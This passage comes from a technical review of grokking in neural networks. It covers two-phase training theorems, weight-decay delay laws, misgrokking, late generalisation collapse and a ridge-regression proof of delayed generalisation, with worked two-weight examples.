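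Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, and place feature learning at a point where the training loss is "already low". They don't say how low for the polynomial task, but they do for a network that learned modular addition with squared error. It reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs, when its training loss was about 0.06. Test accuracy became high after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when the test loss also fell below 0.06. The training loss kept falling towards zero during this delay, so the gradient had not vanished. The delay was also modest, with generalisation taking 1.5 to 2 times as long as fitting. In the division run of Power and colleagues, near-perfect test accuracy took about a thousand times as long as near-perfect training accuracy.

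The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as fitting the training data. If it means reaching zero training loss, Boursier and colleagues are right about gradient flow with squared error, because the gradient is then zero and the weights stop moving. The experiments of Kumar and colleagues are counterexamples if a low loss or perfect accuracy is enough. Gning and Dohmatob also find a delay without weight decay in their model with one informative coordinate.

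The choice of threshold can even create the appearance of a delay. Kumar and colleagues revisited Liu and colleagues' task, in which one network learns to imitate another. The outputs are continuous, so "accuracy" means the share of outputs within some chosen distance of the right value. In the same training run, the accuracy curves showed a long delay for some choices of that distance but not for others. The training and test losses fell together throughout. This somewhat weakens the earlier evidence that weight decay controls the delay, at least for that task.

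Kumar and colleagues also explain the inverse relation between weight decay and delay differently. They cite a proof that weight decay changes the network's features at a rate proportional to λ. If so, feature learning would take a time of order 1/λ, as norm reduction does. In a transformer trained on modular addition, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. The 1/λ scaling therefore doesn't show which process produces the improvement, and Musat's analysis suggests that the two may not be separate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear, despite the widely observed correlation.

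### Movement caused by gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and the noise in these estimates causes the slow drift along the manifold that Li and colleagues described. Boursier and colleagues cite later work by Vivien and colleagues proving that, in diagonal linear networks, the drift leads to sparse solutions.

With step size η, each noisy step moves the weights a distance of order η in a random direction. These movements cancel on average, but the curvature of the loss leaves a systematic drift of order η² per step. Drifting a fixed distance therefore takes about 1/η² steps, while fitting the data takes about 1/η. Halving the step size should double the fitting time and quadruple the delay. With weight decay of strength λ, the delay is about 1/(ηλ) steps, so halving the step size should only double it. In principle, varying the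 step size could therefore distinguish the two causes.

The noise must also persist once the model fits the training data exactly. If every training example has zero squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so ordinary batch sampling no longer moves the weights. Fresh random noise added to the labels at each step would still move them. Gradient noise cannot explain the delays that Kumar and colleagues or Prieto and colleagues observed, because both used the full training set at every step.

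### Penalties other than the norm

A penalty other than the squared norm can also cause a slow phase. Junior et al. considered gradient descent with step size η on F(w) + λh(w), where h is a general penalty that may have kinks. The squared-norm theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not cover such penalties. Two important examples are the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse solutions, and the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low rank.

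Their theorem assumes that the training loss F is steep enough around the initial weights w₀ for gradient descent to reach a fit without going further than r. Specifically, it requires 4F(w₀) < r²χ, where χ is the smallest value of ‖∇F‖²/F at points within distance r of w₀ where the loss is not zero. For small enough λ and η, training first gets close to a fit near w₀. After roughly 1/(ηλ) more steps, the penalty gets close to its smallest value among the fitted solutions.

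The theorem gives a time scale and an endpoint for the optimisation, but not its trajectory. It also doesn't imply generalisation. Junior et al. conclude that the time to generalise is proportional to 1/(ηλ) if the bias that h introduces is "aligned with generalization".

The two-weight model shows why that condition matters. With a single training example, whose inputs are 1 and 2 and whose label is 2, the fitted solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. A small penalty on the squared norm leads to (0.4, 0.8), and a small penalty on the sum of absolute values leads to (0, 1). Training takes a time of order 1/λ to reach either solution. If the true rule is to output the second number, the sparse solution has zero test loss and the minimum-norm solution has a test loss of 0.2 (for independent test inputs with mean zero and variance one). If the true rule is 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂, the two losses are swapped.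 The training example is the same under both rules, so one cannot tell from the training dynamics which penalty is better.

Junior et al. found the corresponding result in sparse recovery, where a linear model must find a vector with few non-zero entries from a limited number of measurements. With the absolute-value penalty, the model first fitted the measurements with a poor solution and recovered the true vector much later. With weight decay alone, the test error also changed abruptly late in training, but the model did not generalise, whatever the size of the initial weights. This is probably the clearest evidence that a slow phase is not enough, because Premise 1 holds for both penalties but only the absolute-value penalty suits a sparse target.

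They also trained a network on addition modulo 97 using 40% of the pairs. The absolute-value penalty, the nuclear norm and weight decay each produced delayed generalisation, and the delay was longer when ηλ was smaller. With the absolute-value penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose while the network generalised.

Junior et al. report that deeper linear networks can find sparse or low-rank solutions without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent on several layers is already biased towards them. They also report that changing only which examples are in the training set can lengthen the delay.

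### A proposed law for the length of the delay

Most of these accounts give only the order of magnitude of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint, propose a formula for training with weight decay:

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(‖w_fit‖² / ‖w_gen‖²), up to a constant factor.

Here w_fit are the weights when the network has fitted its data, w_gen are the weights after it has generalised, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. They put γ at ηλ for stochastic gradient descent, and at ηλ or more for AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Their formula is close to that of Liu and colleagues, but uses measured norms instead of an assumed good range.

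The formula was tested in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. At the moment of fitting, a version of the formula predicted the remaining delay with an average error of about 35%.

Other results fit less well. The formula implies that the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio should be constant, but the average of this quantity ranged from 434 to 625 as λ went from 1 to 0.1. The time to generalise multiplied by the step size should also stay roughly constant if the norms do, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as the step size fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. Generalisation therefore took about 120 times as long with a step size 20 times smaller.

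The theory behind the formula is less well supported than the measurements. Truong and colleagues derived the formula for stochastic gradient descent, but in their own test stochastic gradient descent never fitted the data, because weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero first. AdamW fitted the data and then generalised. With ηλ = 0.001, they measured a shrinkage of about 0.0014 per step in the squared norm and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. But weight decay alone would multiply the squared norm by 0.999² at each step, a shrinkage of about 0.002. The measured shrinkage is slower, as expected if the training gradient partly counteracts weight decay.

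The preprint's argument also assumes that the test loss stays high while the norm is well above its final value, which is roughly the content of premises 2 and 3. The preprint is therefore decent evidence about how long the delay lasts on modular tasks where the network does generalise, but not evidence that a shrinking norm leads to generalisation.

Truong and colleagues also claim that generalisation is delayed only if the norm is larger when the model fits the training data than after it generalises. In 15 runs on sparse parity with weight decay, the norm rose and there was no delay, as they predicted. Prieto and colleagues trained without weight decay and did observe a delay on sparse parity while the norm rose, so the claim can hold only for training with weight decay.

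### Curvature can grow without generalisation

In another 2026 preprint, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu looks for the cause in the shape of the training loss rather than in the norm. Xu updated the weights on two small batches of training examples, one after the other, in both orders. The order makes no difference if the loss is locally flat, so Xu used the difference between the resulting weights, relative to the step sizes, as a proxy for curvature.

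Xu trained small transformers with weight decay on six operations modulo 97. The transformers generalised on four of them: addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². On the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, test accuracy never exceeded 78%. In all 12 runs that generalised at the standard step size, the curvature proxy began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and it eventually grew at least 513-fold.

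Curvature still grew 30- to 50-fold in the runs that failed to generalise, and early in training its curves overlapped with those from the runs that succeeded. Growing curvature might therefore work as an early warning, but it does not show by itself that generalisation will follow. Xu also repeatedly pushed the weights in the directions found from the curvature measurements, but none of the 27 runs generalised sooner than usual.

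Xu argues that generalisation requires movement outside the main directions of the training path, because blocking that movement completely prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. This result is hard to interpret, since confining the weights to 16 random directions out of about 290,000 had the same effect. Partial blocking delayed generalisation by 20 to 25%, whereas the random control made almost no difference. But the random control is a weak comparison, because it mostly rescales the whole gradient, which AdamW largely corrects for. The study has a single author, three random seeds and one family of tasks. Its finding that curvature can grow without generalisation is better supported than its proposed mechanism, because a few examples are enough to establish it.

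The most informative experiment in the preprint varied the step size. Across six values from 0.00003 to 0.01, the average time to generalise ranged from about 136,000 steps to about 200. Whether generalisation occurred at all depended on the operation, not the step size, since the same four operations generalised at every value and the same two did not.

The other accounts allow the same division. A loss that never reaches zero, slowly changing features, gradient noise and various penalties can each determine when the weights move and where they go. Each account explains a lower test loss only if the weights move to a solution that suits the target.

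## What the training dynamics fix about test loss and what they leave open

The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues predicts when the test loss L can change, provided L is a continuous function of the weights, even though the theorem itself does not involve test loss. L can hardly change while the weights hardly move, whatever the unseen inputs and their labels are. The theorem does not determine whether a change in L is an improvement.

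### When the test loss can change

At times much longer than the fitting time but much shorter than 1/λ, the weights are close to Φ(w₀), where training without weight decay would end. The test loss is therefore close to L(Φ(w₀)), and the difference between them vanishes as λ goes to zero.

The slow equation also limits how far the weights can drift. In slow time s = λt, they move at speed ‖P(w)w‖, which is at most ‖w‖, and ‖w‖ never rises in the slow phase. So by time s they have moved at most s times their norm at Φ(w₀). With λ = 0.001, they have moved at most 1% of that norm by t = 10 and 10% by t = 100, apart from the small error of the limiting equation.

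The training dynamics explain, without any assumption about the data, why the test loss stays flat for a while. This flat stretch counts as a plateau, in the sense used for grokking, only if the test loss is high there. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives no value for L(Φ(w₀)). Gning and Dohmatob similarly write that an explanation of grokking must identify why test performance remains poor after training accuracy has become high.

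Accuracy on a finite test set is not a continuous function of the weights, because a tiny change in the weights can push an output across a decision boundary. Accuracy could therefore change somewhat during the flat stretch if many test outputs were close to a boundary at Φ(w₀).

The limiting slow path does not depend on λ if time is measured in units of 1/λ. Test-loss curves from runs with different small values of λ should therefore nearly coincide when plotted against λt, whatever the data. Liu and colleagues measured an inverse relation between weight decay and delay, which fits this prediction. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) adds weaker support from 20 transformer runs at five strengths of weight decay. Among the runs that grokked, those with stronger weight decay tended to generalise earlier, but the paper presents this only as a description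 of those runs.

The time scale 1/λ also depends on the optimiser. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, propose fitting the data first and then switching to weight decay with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They choose the momentum so that the weights shrink as fast as possible without oscillating. In a quadratic approximation of the loss around the fitted solution, this reduces the time needed to shrink the norm from about 1/λ to about 1/√λ, and the number of steps from about 1/(ηλ) to about 1/√(ηλ), where η is the step size. For η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that is roughly 320 steps instead of 100,000.

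On modular addition, a method that speeds up norm reduction converged faster than standard optimisers and brought generalisation forward. This is some evidence that norm reduction determines the length of the delay on that task.

### Whether the test loss rises or falls

If L is differentiable, the chain rule and the slow equation dw/ds = −P(w)w give its rate of change during the slow phase:

dL/ds = −⟨∇L(w), P(w)w⟩,

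where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The norm can only fall along this path, but the test loss has no such guarantee, because ∇L(w) can point in a different direction from w, the gradient of half the squared norm. It falls when the steepest norm-reducing direction on the manifold is also one that reduces the test loss, and rises when that direction increases the test loss.

The training set and the initial weights determine the manifold, the projection P and the whole slow path, but not the test-loss gradient ∇L(w), which depends on the unseen inputs and their labels.

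If the slow phase changes the network's prediction for any unseen input, no theorem about the weights and the training loss alone can imply that the test loss falls for every target. Suppose the prediction for one such input changes from p to q. If the true label is p, the squared error on that input rises from zero. If the true label is q, the error falls to zero. The training set is compatible with either label because it does not contain the input.

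More elaborate theories also have a separate term for the data. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) study a broad class of networks trained with squared error and weight decay. They divide the input space into regions around the training examples and separately bound three parts of the expected test error, which are the optimisation error, the prediction variation and the data term. The optimisation error reflects how well the network fits its examples, and the prediction variation reflects how much its output oscillates within the regions. Both can shrink during training, and they describe delayed generalisation as the case in which the optimisation error becomes small before the prediction variation has decayed.

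The third part, the data error, depends on the noise in the labels and on how well the sampled inputs represent the target within each region. Its bound contains no weights, so further training cannot lower the bound. If the target varies sharply between neighbouring training inputs, even a perfectly smooth fit can be wrong almost everywhere. The theory also assumes that the inputs have a probability density, but the inputs in modular arithmetic come from a finite table and have no density.

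### One training run, three targets

An example constructed for this report illustrates the sign problem. The model is again ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (0, 3). It has one training input, (1, 0), with label 1, and its training loss is ½(w₁ − 1)².

The training loss does not depend on w₂, so only weight decay changes w₂, and w₂ = 3e^(−λt) exactly. The other weight, w₁, approaches 1/(1 + λ) at rate 1 + λ. With λ = 0.001, w₁ is within about 0.1% of 1 by t = 10, while w₂ is still 2.97. By then the model has fitted its training data. The slow phase moves the weights (w₁, w₂) from about (1, 3) to about (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution.

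Now suppose the held-out input is (0, 1), with label a. The model predicts w₂, so the test loss is ½(w₂ − a)². The chain-rule formula gives dL/ds = −(w₂ − a)w₂, so the test loss falls while w₂ is above a and rises once w₂ is below it. The table gives the test loss for three values of a.

| λt | w₂ | Test loss for a = 0 | Test loss for a = 1.5 | Test loss for a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 0 |
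| 0.01 | 2.97 | 4.41 | 1.08 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 2.71 | 3.68 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 4.06 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 4.5 |

With a = 0 this is delayed generalisation. With a = 3 the model's prediction for the held-out input starts out correct and gradually becomes wrong. With a = 1.5 the test loss falls to zero partway through training and then climbs back to its initial value, so the best time to stop depends on a label that is not in the training set. The weights, the training loss and the norm follow the same course in all three cases. The timing is also the same, with little change in the test loss before λt reaches about 0.1.

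Replacing a by 3 − a swaps the initial and final test losses. So for every label where the slow phase lowers the test loss, there is another where it raises the test loss by the same amount. The no-free-lunch theorem develops this idea for learning in general.

Musat's addition example is a more favourable case because its minimum-norm solution is also the correct rule. The same is true of his three-weight version, where runs from four starting points all moved towards (1, 1, 1).

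### Random initial weights make a fall likely in linear models

For linear models, the objection that the case a = 3 is contrived is largely correct. The initial weights in that case happened to contain the right answer. Real initial weights are random, so what remains of them after training is far more likely to be noise than part of the right answer.

In linear regression, the fast phase ends at ŵ + Pw₀, the minimum-norm solution ŵ plus a leftover of the initial weights, which the slow phase shrinks to e^(−s)Pw₀. Suppose that the initial weights have mean zero and are independent of the data. When one averages the test loss, ½(w · x − y)² for an unseen input x with label y, over the initial weights, the terms that are linear in w₀ cancel, which leaves

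average test loss = L(ŵ) + ½e^(−2s) · E[(x · Pw₀)²],

where E averages over the initial weights and the unseen inputs. The second term can only shrink. So the average test loss never rises in the slow phase, for any target and any distribution of inputs. In the two-weight example with a = 3, starting from w₂ = 3 takes the test loss from 0 to 4.5, but starting from w₂ = −3 takes it from 18 to 4.5. The average falls from 9 to 4.5.

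This is the best case for an explanation based on optimisation alone, because it determines the sign while assuming nothing about the target except that it is independent of the initial weights. But it does not determine how good the final solution is, because L(ŵ) depends on the data.

A lemma of Muscarnera and colleagues shows how much can remain. They consider n examples and p weights with n smaller than p, independent standard normal inputs, and a linear target with weights w*. When n and p are large, the expected squared error of a fitted solution is approximately

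(1 − n/p)‖w*‖² + (average squared distance from ŵ) + (a term for label noise).

The slow phase removes the second term. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights and no noise, the remaining error is 90% of ‖w*‖². A model that always predicts zero has an error of ‖w*‖², so the minimum-norm solution is barely better. The test loss would fall late, potentially by a large amount, but the model would still not generalise usefully.

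The lemma is about linear regression. Muscarnera and colleagues looked for a similar relation in neural networks by varying the size of the initial weights in networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Among the fitted networks, test loss grew roughly as the cube of the weight norm. Some of this growth may come from larger outputs, since cross-entropy is higher for more confident mistakes, but test accuracy also varied with the norm. This is reasonable evidence for premise 3 on ordinary images, though it compares separate networks rather than following a single network through its slow phase.

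The averaging argument depends on predictions being linear in the weights. In a network with several layers, the slow phase can replace one way of fitting the data with another, as well as erase what remains of the initial weights. The average over random initial weights then has no guaranteed sign.

### Why a gradual change looks sudden

In the two-weight example with a = 0, the test loss is 4.5e^(−2λt). On a linear time axis, it falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, with no plateau or sudden drop. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios of time, so the first few units of training take up as much space as the thousands that follow, and the loss looks flat until λt is close to 1.

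With λ = 0.001, the loss falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value between about t = 53 and t = 1,150, a 22-fold increase in t. On a logarithmic axis running from t = 0.1 to t = 100,000, this drop takes up less than a quarter of the axis. Making λ smaller moves the curve to the right without making it steeper.

Measuring accuracy instead of loss can create a jump. Suppose the held-out answer counts as correct when it is within 0.1 of the label 0. Accuracy then goes from 0 to 1 at λt = ln 30, or about 3.4, when the test loss has already fallen by 99.9%. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly cautions that grokking may be abrupt only under a particular metric, such as accuracy.

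### A switch that is sharp even on a logarithmic axis

A simple exponential always takes 22 times as long to fall to 10% of its starting value as to fall to 90%, so it cannot explain every sharp transition. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that some networks switch much more sharply. Their theorem also covers classification with separable data, which the two-phase theorem excludes.

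The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^k for some fixed k. A two-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous with k = 2, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it requires a smooth activation function. Training starts from weights αθ̄, where α is large and θ̄ is a fixed vector for which the network outputs zero on every input. The weight decay λ is small and shrinks like a power of 1/α.

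For any c between 0 and 1, and in the limit of large α, the theorem describes the network shortly before and shortly after the time (1/λ)ln α:

- At time (1 − c)(1/λ)ln α, the network still makes the predictions of a kernel solution, a linear model built on its initial features. In classification this is the linear model with the largest margin, and in regression it is the fitted linear model with the smallest weights.
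- At some time between (1/λ)ln α and (1 + c)(1/λ)ln α, the weights are close to a KKT point of a different problem, which is to maximise the margin of the full network or, in regression, to minimise the norm of all its weights. In classification, only the direction of the weights has to be close.

With c = 0.1, the two times differ by a factor of at most 1.22, compared with 22 for the exponential.

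The switch happens because weight decay first shrinks the weights with almost no change in their direction. At time t their size is about αe^(−λt), so the output contains a factor of about (αe^(−λt))^k. While this factor is huge, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the labels, and the initial features barely change. With α = 1,000, λ = 0.001 and k = 2, the factor starts at a million and falls to about a thousand at t = 3,450 and about 1 at t = 6,900. Small changes in direction are then no longer enough, so the features have to change for the network to keep fitting its data.

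Lyu and colleagues also challenge Liu and colleagues' idea that networks generalise well within a certain range of weight norms. Shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous classifier by the same factor leaves every predicted class unchanged, so any classifier that exists at a large norm also exists at a small one. A small norm therefore cannot help by ruling out bad classifiers. Lyu and colleagues argue that the norm matters because it determines which kind of solution training favours.

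Both solutions in the theorem are functions of the training set, and the theorem does not establish which has the lower test loss. Its guarantee is also weaker for the late solution than for the early one, because it guarantees only a KKT point and, as Boursier and colleagues point out, does not cover what happens later in training.

In matrix completion, the values of the hidden entries determine whether the early or the late solution has the lower test loss. Lyu and colleagues start from multiples of the identity matrix and prove that the early solution fits the visible entries and fills every hidden entry with zero. They tested this on a 97 by 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible, an α of 10 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The training loss was minimal after about 10 steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million. The formula (1/λ)ln α gives about 230,000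 steps at their step size, which is roughly right for an asymptotic result. If all the hidden entries had been zero, the early solution would have been perfect, and the late one could only have been worse.

The multiplication table has rank 1, and the solution reached late in training tends to have low rank. Lyu and colleagues prove that training eventually recovers a matrix almost exactly, but only under certain assumptions about the data: the matrix has low rank, no row carries too much of its structure, and enough randomly chosen entries are visible.

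### Misgrokking

The theorem applies whether the late solution generalises well or badly, so Lyu and colleagues looked for data on which the switch would worsen generalisation. They used a diagonal linear network, which computes w · x with coefficients wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All the uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value, so every coefficient starts at zero.

The kernel solution for this network is the separating rule with the largest L2 margin, which is the gap between the two classes when the coefficients have a fixed Euclidean norm. The late solution should be the rule with the largest L1 margin, which fixes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead, although the proof only guarantees a KKT point. L1 margins favour rules that use few coordinates, while L2 margins are better suited to rules that spread their weight over many.

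In the first experiment, each input was a random string of 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, and only three of those entries determined the label. With 256 examples, an initial weight norm of 128 and λ = 0.001, the network quickly fitted its training set but at first failed to generalise. Test accuracy later rose sharply to 100%.

The sample size helps to explain this. By standard bounds, a rule with the largest L2 margin generalises once there are on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples, while a rule with the largest L1 margin needs on the order of 3² × ln 100,000, or about 100. These bounds omit constant factors, but 256 examples are far too few for the L2 rule and plausibly enough for the L1 rule.

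In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues drew a random direction w* and random normal inputs, labelled each input by which side of w* it fell on, and then moved the two classes apart along w* to leave a gap of 25. They trained on 32 examples. This time the network fitted its training set and had 100% test accuracy early on. They used the term misgrokking for what happened after much longer training, when test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

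This is presumably because a random direction in many dimensions gives each coordinate only a tiny share of the gap. A rule has to combine all the coordinates to use the whole gap, since any few of them contain mostly noise. But with only thirty-two examples, a rule that relies on a few coordinates can fit them by coincidence.

Premise 1 of the optimisation-based explanation holds in both experiments, but premises 2 and 3 are false in the second. Misgrokking also answers the objection about random initial weights. Every coefficient here started at zero, so the initial weights did not already contain the answer. The early solution generalised because an L2 margin suited the data.

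The two experiments differ in the target, the distribution of the inputs and the number of examples, so they cannot show which difference matters most. They do show that the same kind of network, trained in the same way, can switch from generalising badly to generalising well, or the reverse.

### Recent reports of late collapse

Lyu and colleagues designed their data to produce misgrokking. Late collapses have since appeared on more familiar tasks, but they seem to have a different cause.

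Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with squared error, no weight decay and initial weights eight times the usual size. The network fitted its training set within 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy peaked at around a million steps. When they continued training to 10 million steps, test accuracy fell to about 0.5 while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this fall anti-grokking. Test accuracy was still above chance, which is 0.1 for ten digits, although their abstract describes a collapse "back to chance".

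In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report the same pattern in a small transformer that learned modular addition. Its average test accuracy was 0.97 in the phase of good generalisation and 0.68 afterwards, while training accuracy stayed at 1.0 throughout. They also saw a late decline in a GPT-2 model that learned to combine synthetic facts.

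In misgrokking, weight decay drives the network away from its good early solution, but the digit network collapsed without any weight decay, and adding some made the collapse much milder. The earlier report *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) also stresses that the collapse occurred without weight decay and on the original training set. So neither the two-phase theorem nor the theorem of Lyu and colleagues explains this collapse.

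Its cause is unclear. One candidate is the optimiser, AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Its steps can therefore remain substantial when the gradient is tiny, whereas ordinary gradient descent would almost stop.

Prakash and Martin instead look for a marker in the weights. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and check whether its spectrum still has outliers that a matrix of well-behaved random entries would lack. They call these outliers correlation traps. In the digit network, no traps appeared until the collapse began. By the end, the first layer averaged 7.5 traps without weight decay and 2 with it. The traps are therefore a promising warning sign, but the evidence that they cause the collapse is weaker, because removing one usually made little difference or lowered test accuracy further.

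*Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a shallow network's test accuracy peaked after grokking and then gradually declined. The paper attributes the decline to growing fluctuations that destabilise the model. That would again be a different process from a steady drift towards smaller weights.

These reports therefore do not replicate misgrokking, but they support the broader point that further training on data a network has already fitted can make it worse as well as better. The curves for the digit network resemble the a = 1.5 case, in which the weights pass through a good solution and keep moving.

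*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports *ungrokking*, in which networks that had generalised perfectly went back to memorising when training continued on a dataset below a critical size. In misgrokking the training data stay fitted, whereas here the researchers changed the training set partway through. But the target stayed the same, and reducing the number of examples was enough to make further training move the network back towards memorisation.

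## A complete proof in ridge regression and the assumption behind each stage

Xu and colleagues object that the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues proves neither that the first solution generalises poorly nor that the later one generalises well. They therefore study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, because it is simple enough for them to prove early fitting, lasting poor generalisation and eventual good generalisation together.

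They find similar gaps in other theoretical work. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi et al., 2024) studies modular addition, but shows only by experiment that gradient descent reaches a small-norm solution that generalises. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2024), which Vardi co-wrote, proves that a network fits its training data after one step and eventually reaches perfect test accuracy, but the proof does not rule out generalisation beginning at the second step.

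### Two speeds in a linear model

The model outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of m fixed features of the input x. The training set has n examples, with n < m. The target is realisable, meaning that it equals w* · φ(x) for some true weights w*. The training loss F(w) is half the mean squared error on the n examples, and the test loss L(w) is the expected squared error on a new input. Gradient descent with step size η minimises F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The initial weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance ν².

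The n training examples span at most n of the m directions in weight space. Let w_⊥ be the part of the weights in the remaining directions, where only weight decay acts. Each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps

w_⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t · w_⊥(0).

In the directions that the data do span, the weights approach the minimiser of the penalised loss. Each step multiplies their distance from it by at most 1 − ημ − ηλ, where μ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of XᵀX/n and X is the matrix of training features. If λ is much smaller than μ, the model fits its data in on the order of 1/(ημ) steps, while the part of the initial weights outside these directions takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to decay.

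The usual convergence proof for ridge regression does not show this difference. It uses the smallest curvature of the penalised loss in any direction, which is λ when m exceeds n, so it gives the same slow rate for the training and test losses. To prove a delay, Xu and colleagues had to treat the two sets of directions separately.

### When the target is zero

Xu and colleagues start with the case where the right answer is always zero, so w* = 0. They prove three bounds:

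- F(w(t)) ≤ (a/2) · (1 − ημ − ηλ)^(2t) · ‖w(0)‖²
- L(w(t)) ≥ κ · (1 − ηλ)^(2t) · (m − n)ν²/2
- ‖w(t)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ)^(2t) · ‖w(0)‖²

Here a is the average squared length of the training feature vectors, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance matrix E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ], so κ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. The lower bound on the test loss holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(m−n)/32), which is about 91% when m exceeds n by 100.

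The bound on the norm already implies eventual generalisation. As the weights go to zero, so does the output for every input, and zero is the correct output. Weight decay would reach the same solution with no training data at all. This last stage of the proof therefore assumes that the target is zero, but it needs no assumption about the number of training examples or how they were chosen.

Now suppose that w* is non-zero and perpendicular to every training feature vector. All the training labels are still zero, so the training run is the same and the weights still go to zero. But the test loss now tends to E[(w* · φ(x))²], the error of a model that has learned nothing about the target. A proof for non-zero targets therefore needs an assumption about sampling to show that the training examples are unlikely to miss so much of the target.

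### What each stage of the general theorem uses

The general theorem covers any realisable target. In its assumptions, listed below, b is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, ε is the largest error that counts as good, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

| Stage | Training and model | Inputs and sampling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fitting | Small step size, small λ, enough features | No condition on how examples are drawn | Realisable, with a norm that limits λ |
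| Lasting poor generalisation | Random initial weights, m sufficiently larger than n | Population covariance without null directions (κ > 0) | Realisable, with a small norm relative to the leftover |
| Eventual generalisation | Small step size, small λ | Independent draws, bounded features, n of order b⁴‖w*‖⁴ log(1/δ)/ε² | Realisable |

Early fitting requires a small λ because weight decay prevents an exact fit. Since w* has zero training loss, its penalised loss is (λ/2)‖w*‖², and the minimiser of the penalised loss has a training loss no larger than this. The requirement of enough features is mostly a convenience that makes the initial weights longer than w* and simplifies a bound. The argument would also work for random labels if the training feature vectors were linearly independent, because any labels could then be fitted exactly. Early fitting is therefore premise 1 again and gives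 little information about the target.

Poor generalisation lasts because of the leftover w_⊥. With high probability its initial squared length is at least (m − n)ν²/2, and as long as the bracket below is positive,

L(w(t)) ≥ κ · [(1 − ηλ)^t · √((m − n)ν²/2) − ‖w*‖]².

A model that starts from zero weights has no leftover, and a model with no more features than examples may have no directions in which a leftover could persist. The condition κ > 0 is about unseen inputs. If the features of every possible input lay in the span of the training features, the leftover would never affect a prediction, and the model would generalise about as soon as it had fitted its data. So even premise 2, that the first solution is bad, depends on a fact about the data that we cannot learn from the training loss.

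Adding features is not enough to satisfy the conditions for this stage. The theorem requires m − n to be at least a constant (8 in the proof) times c/(κν²), where c is the test loss that counts as poor. But feature vectors of length at most b cannot vary much in all m directions, so κ is at most b²/m. The condition can therefore hold only if ν² is larger than 8c/b², however large m is.

To establish eventual generalisation, the proof again compares the penalised minimiser with w*, which shows that the minimiser's norm is at most ‖w*‖. It then uses uniform convergence, which guarantees that, with enough independent examples and bounded features, the training loss is close to the test loss for all linear models with norm at most ‖w*‖ at once. Since the minimiser has a low training loss, its test loss must also be low.

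This is a proved version of premise 3. The small norm helps because the true rule also has a small norm, and because n is large relative to that norm. Doubling ‖w*‖ multiplies the required number of examples by 16. With b² = 1.5, ‖w*‖ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit constant in the generalisation bound gives about 200 million examples, and the model would need even more features than that. Worst-case bounds like this are usually very pessimistic, and many fewer examples may be enough in practice. Without such assumptions, weight decay can lead to a solution that doesn't generalise at all. For example, in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the slow drift ends at chance accuracy when there are more noise features than examples.

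### How long the delay lasts

Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is at most c. The general theorem gives

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖w(0)‖²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln[((m − n)ν²/2) / (√(c/κ) + ‖w*‖)²] / (4ηλ).

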